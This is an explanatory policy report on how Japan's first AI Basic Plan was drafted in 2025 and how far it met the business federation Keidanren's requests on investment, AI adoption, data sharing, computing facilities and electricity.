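# Keidanren's recommendations for Japan's first AI Basic Plan (2025)

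## How Japan's first AI Basic Plan was drawn up

The AI Basic Plan is the Japanese government's programme of measures on artificial intelligence. The Cabinet adopted the first edition on 23 December 2025, under a law that parliament had passed in May. Keidanren (the Japan Business Federation), the main lobby for the country's large companies, sent the government its recommendations for the plan in 2025. Many other groups also wanted to give their views, and officials had less than four months to write the plan.

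The plan starts from the government's view, reported in Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), that Japan trails other advanced nations and even countries with smaller economies in AI development, and that the gap is widening every year. The government hopes to catch up by using the country's high-quality data and communications networks.

### The AI Promotion Act

The law took about two years to prepare. Shinnosuke Fukuoka's *Reading the New AI Law* (2025), a newsletter by a lawyer who later advised on the plan, traces it to the AI Strategy Council, which the government convened in May 2023. A study group on AI legislation followed in August 2024 and delivered its report on 4 February 2025, and the bill reached parliament on 28 February. The government said the law was needed because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and the public was increasingly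 uneasy about the technology.

The result is the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), or the AI Promotion Act for short. Most of its 28 articles concern the national government, which must draw up and carry out AI policy, use AI in its own offices, and provide the legislation and money the policy needs. The government must also widen access to computing facilities and datasets, train specialists, and take part in writing international norms.

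One article of the Act sets out two duties for any business that develops, provides or uses AI. Companies "are to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and they must cooperate with government measures. The first duty, to use more AI, is unusual in a law that also deals with AI's risks. The Act addresses those risks in its basic principles, one of which covers crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Under the Act, citizens should also try to understand AI better and to cooperate with public policy.

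The government has two main powers over how others develop and use AI. Article 13 directs it to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 directs it to study AI trends, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures". No article sets a fine or other penalty, or lets officials enter a company's premises or compel it to hand over documents. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, adds that the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, so the government would have to rely on the article's general wording to do this.

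Keita Nakayama of Waseda University sees a case for this light-touch approach, since stricter rules might weaken Japanese research and competitiveness. But Nakayama (2025), in *Trends and Essential Issues in Japan's Science and Technology Law and Policy on AI*, also argues that vagueness may make companies hold back because they cannot tell which uses are lawful. The Act also does not settle who is liable when an AI product injures someone. In a resolution of 27 May 2025, which Nakayama quotes, an upper house committee asked the government to consider rules graded by risk if existing law cannot handle new dangers. It also asked the government not to impose excessive burdens or disclosure demands on companies.

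A business lobby therefore had little reason to fear penalties from the plan, but the plan could steer ministries, budgets and future guidance.

### What a basic plan is, and who writes it

Japan often passes a "basic law" that sets out principles and duties and requires a Cabinet-approved plan listing what the ministries will do. Science policy and digital policy work this way, and the government has to keep the AI plan consistent with the plans in those fields. A Cabinet decision commits the ministries but places no legal duty on companies. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the official translation of the adopted text, names the responsible ministries after each measure and usually marks which one leads.

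Under Article 18 of the Act, the AI Strategy Headquarters drafts the plan, the prime minister takes the draft to the Cabinet, and the government publishes the result without delay. The article sets no deadline and does not require the government to consult anyone outside it.

The Headquarters is effectively the Cabinet, with the prime minister as chair, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies, and every other minister as a member. Staff in the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister on policies involving several departments, handle the administrative work and the drafting.

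Outside advice comes mainly through an expert panel, which comments on drafts. The Headquarters is to consult the panel's members again whenever it reviews or revises the plan. Sixteen members attended the meeting on 4 November 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Second Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025). Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Seven of the sixteen worked for companies: Sony, the electronics group NEC, the data-centre operator Sakura Internet, the AI firms ABEJA and Sakana AI, the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, and Cork, whose president conveyed the content industry's concerns. The rest were mostly academics and lawyers.

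### From outline to Cabinet decision

The government set up the Headquarters on 1 September 2025, and it first met later that month under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. The Japan Times reported that ministers already had a draft outline at that meeting and hoped to finish the plan by the end of the year. The draft, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Basic Plan (Discussion Draft)*, has the same four chapters and four policy headings as the December text. The expert panel first met on 19 September.

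In October Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba as prime minister, and Kimi Onoda became minister for AI strategy. The change of government left the structure and the deadline as they were but introduced new vocabulary. Onoda told the panel on 4 November that AI was part of Takaichi's programme of "crisis-management investment", meaning public and private spending to make the country less vulnerable. The September outline does not use the phrase, while the adopted plan puts AI at the core of both "risk management investment" and "growth investment".

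At that November meeting, the ministries explained what each would contribute, and the members reviewed the outline. They disagreed about numerical targets. Some wanted them as an incentive, while others warned that organisations would adopt AI just to meet the number. Two members disliked the expression national "counter-offensive", one because foreigners could misread it and the other because it implied that Japan was trying to catch up. The plan kept the expression, which the official translation renders as "strategic offensive". Matsuo concluded that the panel broadly accepted the outline, and the members agreed to form six working groups for the period after the plan's adoption.

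The public could comment on the plan's outline from 21 to 27 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *Summary of Results of the Call for Comments on the Outline of the AI Basic Plan* (2025) records 603 comments, 171 from organisations and 432 from individuals. Two thirds of the organisations' comments (113) dealt with the chapter on concrete measures, compared with about two fifths of those from individuals, who wrote more often about the plan's basic idea.

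Several groups complained that the consultation was too short. In its *Opinion on the Outline of the AI Basic Plan* (2025), the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called the short period extremely regrettable and doubted that the government meant to respect the public's views. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation led by Hiroshi Mikitani, the founder of the online retailer Rakuten, filed ten pages of comments on the last day. In its *Opinion on the Outlines of the AI Basic Plan and the Guidelines* (2025), it argued that a plan which depends on private companies needs their cooperation, and that nobody can gather an industry's views in about a week. It asked for a month instead. It also complained that many of the outline's clipped phrases had no proper verb and could be read in more than one way.

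Officials replied that they had set the comment period to meet the goal of finishing the plan within the year. This does not fully justify the short period, because the government had chosen that goal itself. No minimum period applied because the consultation was voluntary, as the Association of New Economy acknowledged. Still, the government had allowed four weeks, over the New Year holiday, for comments on the study group's report that preceded the Act.

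On 5 December, eight days after the consultation closed, the panel had a full draft. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (Third Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025) records a two-hour discussion, after which the members left the final wording to the chair. Officials then opened another one-week consultation, to 11 December, but only on the guidelines for the proper development and use of AI, which they were preparing alongside the plan. Outsiders could therefore comment formally only on an outline of the plan, not on its full text. In its *Opinion on the Draft Guidelines* (2025), the Japan Association of New Economy repeated its request for a one-month comment period and added that the government should have shown how the first round of comments had changed the guidelines.

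The Headquarters approved both documents as drafted at a ten-minute meeting on 19 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Headquarters (Third Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025). At the meeting, Takaichi ordered a fuller edition of the plan by the summer of 2026, with investment targets and a roadmap for public and private spending. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

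### The shape of the plan

The adopted plan opens with a chapter on its goal, to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The second chapter sets out principles and policies, the third lists measures, and the fourth deals with follow-up and revision. Three principles run through it: promote innovation while reducing risk, adjust quickly as the technology changes, and treat domestic and foreign policy as one. The measures fall under four headings:

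1. Under "Adopt AI", the government wants people, companies and public bodies across Japan to use AI routinely and to share more of the data that it needs.
2. Under "Create AI", it wants Japan to develop AI of its own, from infrastructure to applications, and to make trustworthiness its competitive edge.
3. Under "Enhance AI Trustworthiness", it promises governance that keeps AI appropriate at home and a leading part for Japan in international rule-making.
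4. Under "Collaborate with AI", it undertakes to adapt industry, employment and social institutions to a society in which people work alongside AI.

The September outline already provided for annual changes to the plan for the time being. The Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan (Draft)*, prepared in 2026 for the second edition, keeps all four headings.

### How a business group could be heard

The simplest way to influence the plan was to send the government a paper, as Japanese industry bodies routinely do. For example, JEITA, the electronics industry's association, published its second set of proposals on the government's science and technology plan in January 2026, titled *Strengthening the Competitiveness of the IT and Electronics Industry and Japan's Path to Winning*. Timing mattered for the AI plan because its four headings were in place by September and did not change. A later paper might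 still affect individual measures and wording, but was unlikely to affect the design.

Federations could comment in the November consultation on the same terms as everyone else, and it led to some changes. Officials promised to add language on international leadership and cooperation with other countries, and to mention regional projects. The adopted text names two such projects. But officials replied to most of the comments they published by saying they would bear the opinion in mind in future policy.

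Onoda told the panel that she had recently been present when the American AI developer Anthropic visited Takaichi. The head of AISI, Japan's public institute for evaluating AI safety, was also there. They discussed trustworthy AI and welcomed an agreement between the company and the institute. On 19 December, Takaichi told her ministers to present the government's spending commitments to companies in their fields and press those companies to invest in turn.

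Finally, employees of Sony and NEC, both Keidanren members, sat on the panel and could comment on the draft line by line. They attended under their own companies' names, however, and the attendance lists include nobody from Keidanren or any other business federation. NEC's Miho Naganuma came closest to arguing for business in general. On 4 November she warned that excessive regulation could hold back innovation and that obligations unique to Japan would raise costs for companies selling abroad. She also asked the government to consider a way to reflect industry's views when carrying out the plan.

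## Keidanren's case to the government

### Who Keidanren represents

On 1 April 2026 Keidanren had 1,580 member companies, 150 member associations and 33 special members, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). Business leaders founded it in August 1946 to help rebuild the economy after the war. In 2002 it merged with Nikkeiren, the employers' federation that dealt with labour relations. Keidanren works out a common position among its members and presses the government to act on it.

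Some of those members, including NTT, Fujitsu and NEC, develop their own language models. The heads of these three companies hold senior posts in Keidanren, but most of its vice chairs in June 2026 came from companies that mainly buy and use AI, including banks, trading houses, a shipping line, a railway and makers of chemicals and construction machinery. Yoshinobu Tsutsui, who became chairman in 2025, comes from the insurer Nippon Life.

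These companies do not all want the same things from AI policy. A developer gains if the government funds and uses Japanese models, while an insurer or a railway may prefer whichever model is best and cheapest, even if it is foreign. Both gain from cheap electricity, shared data and tax relief, so a federation that needs its members' agreement can make those requests most easily.

Keidanren has no committee for AI. In Keidanren's *Fiscal 2025 Activity Plans for Policy Committees* (2025), dated 29 May, the work falls to several:

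- The industrial competitiveness committee was to study AI and robots, along with semiconductors, as priority fields.
- The creative economy committee was to follow generative AI and press for suitable conditions for the content industry.
- The committee on intellectual property and international standards was to seek intellectual property rules that keep pace with AI.

The digital economy committee dealt with data, and its entry does not mention AI. No committee's entry mentions the AI Basic Plan, although that same month parliament passed the law requiring the plan.

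Keidanren was better organised to deal with AI in May 2019, when it had a task force on AI strategy that signed an opinion on the government's draft AI principles. Its closest equivalent to a permanent AI office is the secretariat's industrial technology bureau, which supports the committees on innovation, the digital economy and intellectual property. Yu Yamada, a senior member of that bureau, presented Keidanren's views on AI to the communications ministry in October 2021.

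### The missing text

No public copy of Keidanren's 2025 recommendations for the AI Basic Plan has been found, so their title, date, length and issuing committee remain unknown. Neither the annual report's list of proposals for April 2025 to March 2026 nor the English-language list in Keidanren's *What's New Archives* (2025) has an entry on the plan. The English-language list also gives the topics of the chairman's press conferences, which did not include AI in 2025.

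Keidanren may still have given the government its views. The annual report lists only Keidanren's main activities, so it may omit a short letter or comment. Keidanren may also have taken part in the November consultation, since the Prime Minister's Office published the comments without the senders' names. Other lobbies' views are easier to trace. BSA, the software industry's association, published its *Recommendations on AI Guidelines and AI Basic Plan* (2025) on 28 October and commented on the outline a month later, on the same day as the Japan Association of New Economy.

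Keidanren's other 2025 papers show what it wanted from the government while officials were writing the plan. The table lists the most relevant ones alongside the drafting timetable.

| Date in 2025 | Keidanren's paper | Progress of the AI Basic Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Proposals for the next science and technology plan | Parliament was considering the AI bill |
| 13 May | Second proposals on sharing industrial data | Parliament was considering the AI bill |
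| 16 September | Annual requests for regulatory reform | The expert panel first met three days later |
| 10 November | Tsutsui's list of important policy issues | The panel had reviewed the outline six days earlier |
| 17 November | Requests to the Takaichi cabinet | Public consultation opened four days later |
| 16 December | Urgent proposals on science and technology | The Headquarters approved the plan three days later |

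Only the April and May papers clearly came before the September outline, and neither was about the AI plan. The November papers came too late to prompt that outline, and by 16 December there was almost no time left to change the plan.

The September requests could also have influenced AI policy through the government's regulatory reform work. Keidanren compiles these requests every year from its members' complaints about rules that hinder business. According to the Cabinet Office's record, officials responsible for regulatory reform told the expert panel on 4 November that they would review existing rules that obstruct the use of AI, one topic at a time. Keidanren formally submitted its requests on 19 December, the day the Headquarters approved the plan. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister who received them, had been in charge of AI strategy until October.

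Keidanren, which had no seat on the AI panel, also had access at a higher level of government. The new Japan Growth Strategy Council, which deals with investment across the economy, including AI, first met on 10 November, the same date as Tsutsui's list of policy issues. Keidanren reports that it used the council to put its proposals on science and technology directly to Prime Minister Takaichi.

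### The case for government action

Tsutsui's *Important Policy Issues* (2025) is two pages long and covers topics ranging from farm policy to a horticultural exhibition. Looking ahead to 2040, it aims to raise Japan's potential growth rate, meaning how fast the economy can grow over the long run. Tsutsui wants Japan to rely on science and technology and on trade and investment, and to become more resilient to shocks. The first of his eight headings is innovation, where he first asks for more domestic investment in growth industries. AI and semiconductors head the list of those industries, which is the only place the paper mentions AI.

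Keidanren explained its reasoning more fully in earlier texts. *Toward a New Leap for Japanese Industry* (April 2024) starts from problems that Japan can no longer put off, above all the shortage of workers and the supply of energy. To deal with the worker shortage, Keidanren proposed adopting AI and robots as thoroughly as possible, so that fewer people can produce more valuable goods and services. This requires computing facilities, systems for sharing data and a stable supply of cheap electricity. Keidanren wanted government and business to agree on a long-term industrial strategy with a clear division of roles, and to expand domestic investment on that basis.

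Keidanren argued in 2023 that Japan needs to be able to develop AI itself, both to compete and to keep competition healthy. AI bought abroad could help relieve Japan's shortage of workers, but if every Japanese company depended on the same few foreign suppliers, those suppliers could raise prices or change their terms, and their customers would have little choice but to accept. The argument should appeal to companies that only use AI as well as to those that build it, provided the Japanese alternatives are good enough.

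The case for government action is convincing for problems that companies cannot solve alone, such as expanding the power grid, setting rules for rival companies to share data, and training a generation of researchers. Planning also matters because data centres and chip factories take years to pay for themselves, and investors need some confidence that policy will last.

The argument is less convincing for tax relief on companies' own investment, which Tsutsui also wants. Keidanren says that companies and their managers must change their mindset and invest more boldly in equipment, research and staff. If managers' caution is holding investment back, tax relief may partly reward projects that companies would have paid for anyway. Tsutsui's paper does not estimate how much extra investment the relief would bring.

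### What companies offer in return

In the November paper, Tsutsui promises that business will be a "front-runner" that pulls the economy forward, and that companies will manage themselves for lasting growth and meet their responsibilities to future generations. He used the same image in his message for Keidanren's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), writing that companies should pave the way for the country in severe times. The November promise has no amount, deadline or penalty. Keidanren could hardly promise more, since it cannot commit its members' money. Yet it asks the government for commitments specific enough to check, such as doubling the main fund for academic research grants, without offering equally specific ones from business.

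Keidanren made proposals on industrial data in May 2025. In June, it and Japan's Digital Agency set up a public-private council where companies and officials could work out how data sharing should operate.

### From "AI-Ready" to "AI-Powered"

Keidanren had been asking for a national effort on AI for more than six years by then, though its reasons had changed. It published its *AI Utilization Strategy*, subtitled *For an AI-Ready Society*, on 19 February 2019, when the most impressive systems recognised images or played board games. In the version presented to the government that year, Keidanren said that deep learning, which these systems used, needed large amounts of data and performed poorly in unfamiliar situations, and that its results were hard to explain.

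The strategy aimed to bring about Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future society that uses digital technology to solve social problems, and through it to achieve the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Keidanren described AI as a public good and said countries and companies that have the technology have a duty to use it for humanity. It set out principles for using AI and guidelines for making companies, individuals and institutions "AI-ready".

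The 2019 strategy also set out how Japan could win in AI. As Yamada's 2021 presentation summarised it, competition would move from the internet into the physical world, where Japanese companies had an advantage in technology and experience. The strategy held that they were good at adjusting digital systems and physical operations to each other, keeping factory data accurate, and running complicated systems as a whole. Companies should therefore rebuild their existing businesses around AI and services. This argument was attractive to Keidanren's members because it made their long manufacturing experience an asset in a field that American internet companies led. But it depended on factory data and know-how remaining scarce, and on Japanese companies turning them into products before others did.

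ChatGPT had made generative AI familiar to the public by the time Keidanren published *AI Utilization Strategy II* on 17 October 2023. Keidanren now treated the question of whether to use AI as settled. It wanted society to become "AI-powered" soon, with people benefiting from AI in every field. It kept its social purpose from 2019 under the name "human-centred AI", meaning AI that helps people live well and leaves nobody behind.

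The 2023 strategy has three parts: active use of AI, handling its risks, and the ability to develop it in Japan. In the strategy's Japanese outline, Keidanren treats the first two as two sides of one task. The risks it lists include governance problems, intellectual property and AI's effect on human abilities. Domestic development is a precondition for use, and it also helps with risk because Japan can then build AI designed to reduce the dangers. Keidanren wanted Japan to develop reliable, high-quality AI while helping to write the rules, so that the two efforts would support each other.

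The argument that using AI requires domestic development has a gap, because companies can use foreign AI without any domestic capacity, and many do. Domestic development is a precondition only for using AI on terms that Japan can influence. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much the country should spend to gain that influence.

Keidanren's 2023 strategy resembles the government's later plan. Its first recommendation was to draw up a comprehensive strategy, two years before the government began to write one. Three of the four policy headings in the Cabinet Office's September 2025 outline, on use, development and governance, cover much the same ground as Keidanren's three parts, and one uses almost the same words. If Keidanren influenced the plan's design, it probably did so through texts like this one, which officials had two years to read. But officials could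 easily have chosen these headings on their own, because use, development and governance are an obvious way to divide AI policy.

### What changed in 2025

On 15 April 2025 Keidanren published *Re:Genesis*, its proposals for the government's next basic plan on science, technology and innovation, which was to start in April 2026. In Keidanren's own judgement, the government adopted much of what it had asked for. The science plan matters for AI because the AI Basic Plan has to be consistent with it. Keidanren set up a special committee on science and technology in May 2025. In 2026 it extended the *Re:Genesis* proposals into a strategy to 2040 that covers schooling, basic research and industrial competitiveness, and said that business would take the lead in carrying it out.

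The change from 2023 is clearest in how Keidanren justified support for AI. In 2019 and 2023, Keidanren had separate strategies for AI, with a social mission. The November 2025 paper treats AI as one of several industries, alongside robots, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and entertainment, that deserve investment because they will make the economy grow. It does not mention Society 5.0 or the Sustainable Development Goals. Tsutsui asks for a strong economy built on "crisis-management investment" and "growth investment", which are Takaichi's terms. Lobbies often adopt a new prime minister's vocabulary to get a hearing, so the language shared by the plan and Keidanren's paper is poor evidence that Keidanren influenced the plan.

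Keidanren and the government also agreed on what was wrong with the economy. The Cabinet Office describes the first plan as a response to population decline, insufficient domestic investment and stagnant wages. Keidanren had been campaigning on all three, but the government had listed them before Tsutsui's paper appeared. BSA quoted the list back to the government on 28 October, almost two weeks before the paper.

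The November paper omits AI's risks, which took up one of the three parts of the 2023 strategy. The paper is a two-page list with little room for them, and Keidanren had not withdrawn its earlier position. Keidanren also kept its older idea about the physical world. In March 2026, after the Cabinet had adopted the plan, it published proposals for a national strategy on robots combined with AI, a field it described as a possible way for Japan to win.

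## Investment, adoption, data and compute: the requests and the plan

In early December 2025, Jiji Press's *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* reported that, according to a draft of the plan, the government wanted half the public to use AI at first and 80 percent eventually, and hoped to attract about ¥1 trillion of private investment. None of these figures appears in the adopted plan, the draft that went to the Headquarters on 19 December, or an earlier full draft from the Cabinet Office.

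The plan therefore has to be judged on its measures, and Keidanren's papers from 2023 to 2025 contain requests on each of the main economic measures. The plan's headings had not changed since the September outline, but officials were still rewriting the text under them in December, after Keidanren's November papers.

### Investment

In April 2024 Keidanren asked the government to continue and expand its measures to promote domestic investment. It addressed the subject again in its September 2025 proposals for the next year's tax reform, and in its programme for fiscal 2026 it calls for "bold" tax measures to support growth investment.

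In the plan, the government commits to investing in research and AI infrastructure with the private sector, "while actively attracting private investment". It intends to use "tax measures conducive to investment promotion", the tax system for research and development, policies for small companies and a 2022 economic security law. The plan does not create a tax break or set a rate. The only sum it gives is the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, about ¥20 billion, which officials cite as a benchmark for Japan's own institute.

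The earlier full draft already included the tax measures, but not the words about attracting private investment. Officials may have kept the aim behind the ¥1 trillion figure and dropped the number. The first edition had no investment targets, and Prime Minister Takaichi ordered them for the next one.

The ¥1 trillion target would have been less demanding than it sounds. The press reports give no deadline and do not make clear whether it was a total or an annual amount. In lecture slides from July 2026, the government's AI Policy Promotion Office (2026) puts Japanese companies' capital investment at ¥80–90 trillion a year, a level that has hardly changed in 30 years. One trillion yen is little more than 1 percent of that. The slides also cite a forecast that the research firm IDC Japan made in April 2025, before the plan existed, that annual investment in data centres alone would rise from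 ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion in 2029.

The plan did least to meet Keidanren's request for continuity. It makes no multi-year funding commitment, and the government will review the whole document every year. Annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a company planning a data centre can learn little from the plan about what support to expect in year three.

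The plan gives no sums, so Keidanren could not use it to hold ministers to an amount. This does not show that the government spent little on AI, because it decides spending and tax separately from the plan. AI minister Kimi Onoda told the expert panel on 4 November that the government would use its economic package to create a large flow of public and private investment.

### Adoption

Keidanren wanted companies and society to adopt AI thoroughly. The plan's first group of measures has the same purpose and starts with the government. The December revision made this part firmer. The earlier full draft only called for officials to make AI part of their everyday work. The adopted version adds that ministry staff will promptly get access to generative AI, and that every central government employee, including those in regional branches, should eventually notice improvements in their work as a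 result. It also provides for unspecified "mechanisms" to make managers use AI first.

The government offers companies two main kinds of help. Small and medium-sized businesses can get subsidies for digital tools and AI. The economy ministry will also make companies' progress with AI visible and concentrate support on those whose reforms are already advancing. The second measure is more useful to Keidanren's large members. It should direct money to companies able to use it, but it may do little for those that have barely started. This matters because, according to the plan, low adoption is holding back AI development in Japan.

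The reported targets for public use would have provided a way to measure progress in this effort. *Public Use of Generative AI to Reach 80% in Future* (2025), a press report that a blog translated into English, puts the starting point at about 25 percent in fiscal 2024. The report is weak evidence for this baseline, but if the figure is right, the government was considering doubling public use in the near term. The expert panel had disagreed about numerical targets in November. In the adopted plan, the government promises to "set appropriate benchmarks and conduct monitoring", a sentence that was not in the earlier full draft. The plan leaves the choice of measure, and of any numerical target, for later.

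On skills, Keidanren wants more support for retraining and for highly specialised staff, and wants workers to move more easily between employers. It published an action plan on job mobility on 10 November 2025. In the Basic Plan, the government promises help with retraining, a revised standard for digital skills and better teaching about AI in schools. It also wants to create "Advanced Essential Workers", people in essential jobs who earn more because they use AI and other digital tools. The Basic Plan has no budget or headcount for any of this. It includes studies of which jobs AI will replace and which it will support, but no measure to make changing employers easier.

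Regulation is the weakest part of the adoption chapter. Keidanren's 2024 strategy called for a thorough review of laws and rules. In the plan, the Cabinet Office is to "conduct inspection and review of existing regulations and systems", and the same sentence appears in the chapter on social change. The sentence doesn't identify a law or set a date.

Other business groups made the same request in more detail. In its comments on the outline, the Japan Association of New Economy (2025) asked the government to name the laws that reserve legal, medical and other professional work for licence holders. It argued that outdated licensing rules discourage Japanese companies from offering AI services and so weaken their position abroad. As an example, it cited a service that did little more than summarise articles on labour questions, which the Justice Ministry considered in August 2025 under the rules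 on legal work by non-lawyers. The adopted plan mentions no such rules.

The association's request is better suited to a plan because anyone could later check whether the government had carried it out. A review that named the rules on who may give legal or medical advice would at least have forced the government to weigh the benefits of AI against the reasons for those rules, such as the serious harm that wrong advice can do.

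Keidanren can pursue the details of regulatory reform through its separate annual requests to the government. It reports that these requests led the government to relax the rules on how companies display the conformity mark on radio equipment. The change is small, but much more specific than anything on regulation in the AI plan.

### Data

Keidanren's most specific requests were about industrial data. It wants Japan to build "data spaces", systems in which companies exchange data under common rules while keeping control of their own data. In its committee plans for fiscal 2025, Keidanren gave top priority to a "trust infrastructure", a way to prove who is at the other end of a connection and that the data are genuine. A parts maker could then check that a request for production data came from its customer. Keidanren planned to ask for a larger budget and suitable conditions for this work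 in its second set of proposals on industrial data.

The government responds in the plan with a "data linkage platform" that would cover medicine, education, farming and construction, as well as industries and research fields in which Japan is strong. It also promises to make its own data machine-readable. The Cabinet Office leads both measures, but the plan has no budget for them and does not mention Keidanren's trust infrastructure. Keidanren thus got the general aim but not the component it had ranked first, though it could continue working on that component through the council it had set up with the Digital Agency.

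The most business-friendly change in the December rewrite also concerned data. The earlier full draft called for attention to data security when building the platform. The adopted text requires "measures addressing the risk of leakage of trade secrets". This matters because a manufacturer will not share process data if a competitor might use the data to learn its methods.

The drafts do not show who asked for this change. It may have been Keidanren, which had campaigned on industrial data for more than a year, but company employees sat on the expert panel, and almost any company with factories would have wanted the same protection.

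The Japan Association of New Economy was less satisfied with the outline's promises on data. It asked what data sharing was meant to achieve, which data the government had in mind, where they would be stored, who would have access and how the platform would operate. It also wanted practical information on techniques such as confidential computing, which protects data during processing. The adopted plan identifies sectors and responsible ministries but leaves storage, access and operation open.

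On personal data, by contrast, the government committed itself to a legislative step. Keidanren had planned to give its views on the review of Japan's personal information law, and wanted rules that considered protection and use together. Under the plan, the Personal Information Protection Commission is to examine when developers need people's consent if their work can count as producing statistics. The idea is that a developer looking for patterns across many records may pose less risk to each person than a company making decisions about individuals. The commission must also consider how to make companies obey the rules, and "aim for early submission to the Diet" of a bill to amend the law.

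This is the plan's most concrete economic promise, although its timing is given only as "early". It offers much of what a business lobby could want on personal data. But the review was already under way in May 2025, so Keidanren's later papers cannot have prompted it. The statistics exception is also narrower than the overall framework Keidanren had in mind.

### Compute and models

The plan is close to Keidanren's request on computing facilities. Keidanren asked in 2024 for infrastructure to process and share data. In the plan, the government commits to speeding up the supply of "sufficient computing resources" and the chips they need, along with data centres, cloud services, networks and electricity. It will develop a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku, support research on AI chips and expand domestic production at each layer of AI infrastructure. It will also develop efficient power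 and communications infrastructure together, a measure called "Watt-Bit Collaboration". The plan does not define "sufficient", so there is no way to tell when the government has supplied enough computing resources.

Keidanren got less than it asked for on electricity. Its 2024 strategy called for cheap, stable power and the active promotion of nuclear energy. In May 2025 its energy committee aimed for electricity prices in line with those abroad. Keidanren expects generative AI to increase electricity demand considerably and wants the government to restart nuclear plants faster, allow new ones and encourage large investments in power stations and the grid.

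The AI plan covers a stable power supply and energy-efficient models, but it sets no goal for electricity prices and doesn't mention nuclear power. These omissions may reflect how ministries divide their work, since the government has a separate energy plan, which the Cabinet adopted in February 2025 and Keidanren wants it to carry out. But a company choosing between Japan and another country for a data centre will compare electricity prices, and the AI plan gives no guidance on them.

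The plan also meets Keidanren's request for domestic AI development, at least as policy. Keidanren argued in 2023 that Japan needed to develop AI that built on its own strengths. The government now wants to avoid "solely relying on other countries" and to develop models suited to Japanese culture and customs. The earlier full draft covered Japan's ability to research and develop AI independently. The adopted version, rewritten in December, adds the ability to operate it.

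Operating AI independently does not always require a Japanese model. The government also supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A Japanese company can run such a model on its own machines even if a foreign company trained it, though it would still depend on a foreign developer for the next version. Many of Keidanren's members may find that trade-off acceptable.

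The plan does not require ministries or companies to prefer Japanese products, and several measures encourage cooperation with foreign businesses. Commenting on the second edition of the plan in 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software industry group, supported wider use of AI but asked the government to preserve openness and international collaboration. Its request addressed the chapter on domestic development, among others, which suggests a concern that support for Japanese AI could disadvantage foreign suppliers. Keidanren has members on both sides of that question. In the first plan, the government promises both autonomy and openness, and the conflict between them will only become visible when officials award contracts and subsidies.

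### What followed in 2026

The government's second plan, published in July 2026, opens with the same three economic problems as the first (Cabinet Office, 2026). The main change is a stronger focus on vertical AI, which is built for one industry or type of work, and physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. The government wants to use both to bring about an "AI transformation" of society, and to make ministries re-examine their own programmes.

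Physical AI was already prominent in the first plan. Vertical AI began as a smaller addition in the December rewrite. The earlier full draft said that creating concrete value now mattered more than the scale of investment in large general-purpose models. The adopted text adds applications "specialized by industry and operations" as an example of what the market values. Seven months later, vertical AI had become one of the government's two priorities.

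The new focus suits both Keidanren and a government worried about labour. Keidanren's members own the factories, railways and hospital suppliers where such systems would run, and it had published its own robot strategy in March. The AI Policy Promotion Office's slides cite a January 2025 estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2 percent, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about 15 million in 30 years. The comparison explains the policy's appeal, but companies would have to buy and install a great deal of the technology to save that much labour.

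On 11 May 2026, Keidanren called for public and private research spending in all fields, not just AI, to reach ¥50 trillion a year, or 5 percent of GDP, by fiscal 2040. The Nation, a Thai newspaper, compares this with ¥22 trillion in fiscal 2023 and reports that Keidanren wanted the proposal reflected in the government's summer growth strategy. Keidanren also asked for a ministry of science and technology to oversee everything from basic research to practical use.

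The target requires spending to grow by almost 5 percent a year for 17 years. It also assumes a nominal GDP of about ¥1,000 trillion, a figure from Keidanren's own scenario in which its proposed reforms succeed. If GDP reached only ¥800 trillion, 5 percent would be ¥40 trillion. Israel and South Korea have already reached or nearly reached that share, spending 6.35 percent and 4.96 percent of GDP in 2023.

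Keidanren wants long-term support for scientific research, with researchers free to follow their curiosity, and concentrated spending on technology with a known use, with targets and progress checks. Most of the AI plan's measures concern technology with a known use, which makes their lack of targets more noticeable. The ¥50 trillion goal includes companies' own spending, so Keidanren has now put a figure on spending that its members would have to share, though the goal doesn't bind any company.

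### Requests and results

The table compares the requests in Keidanren's papers with the plan of December 2025.

| Subject | Keidanren's request | Adopted plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment incentives | Stronger support, including tax relief | Use of tax measures, no amounts | Met in part |
| Continuity of support | Continued investment measures | No multi-year funding, annual review | Not taken up |
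| Use of AI | Thorough adoption | Measures for ministries, companies and regions | Met, without targets |
| Skills | Retraining and easier job changes | Retraining, no measure on job changes | Met in part |
| Regulation | Thorough review | Review with no named laws or dates | Left vague |
| Industrial data | Data spaces with a trust infrastructure | Data platform and trade-secret protection | Met in part |
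| Personal data | Rules that balance protection and use | Bill on consent rules, including for AI development | Met in part |
| Computing facilities | Better computing infrastructure | Data centres, chips and a new supercomputer | Met, without capacity goals |
| Electricity | Cheap, stable power and more nuclear energy | Stable, efficient power only | Met in part |
| Domestic models | Stronger Japanese development | Support for domestic and open models | Met as policy, without a budget |

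## How far safety measures should reach

Keidanren and the government largely agreed about AI's risks, and both wanted companies to manage them voluntarily under guidance without penalties. Opposition came mainly from newspaper publishers, who wanted a new law, and from members of the public worried about false information and copyright. Some members of the expert panel accepted voluntary guidance but wanted the government to check whether companies followed it.

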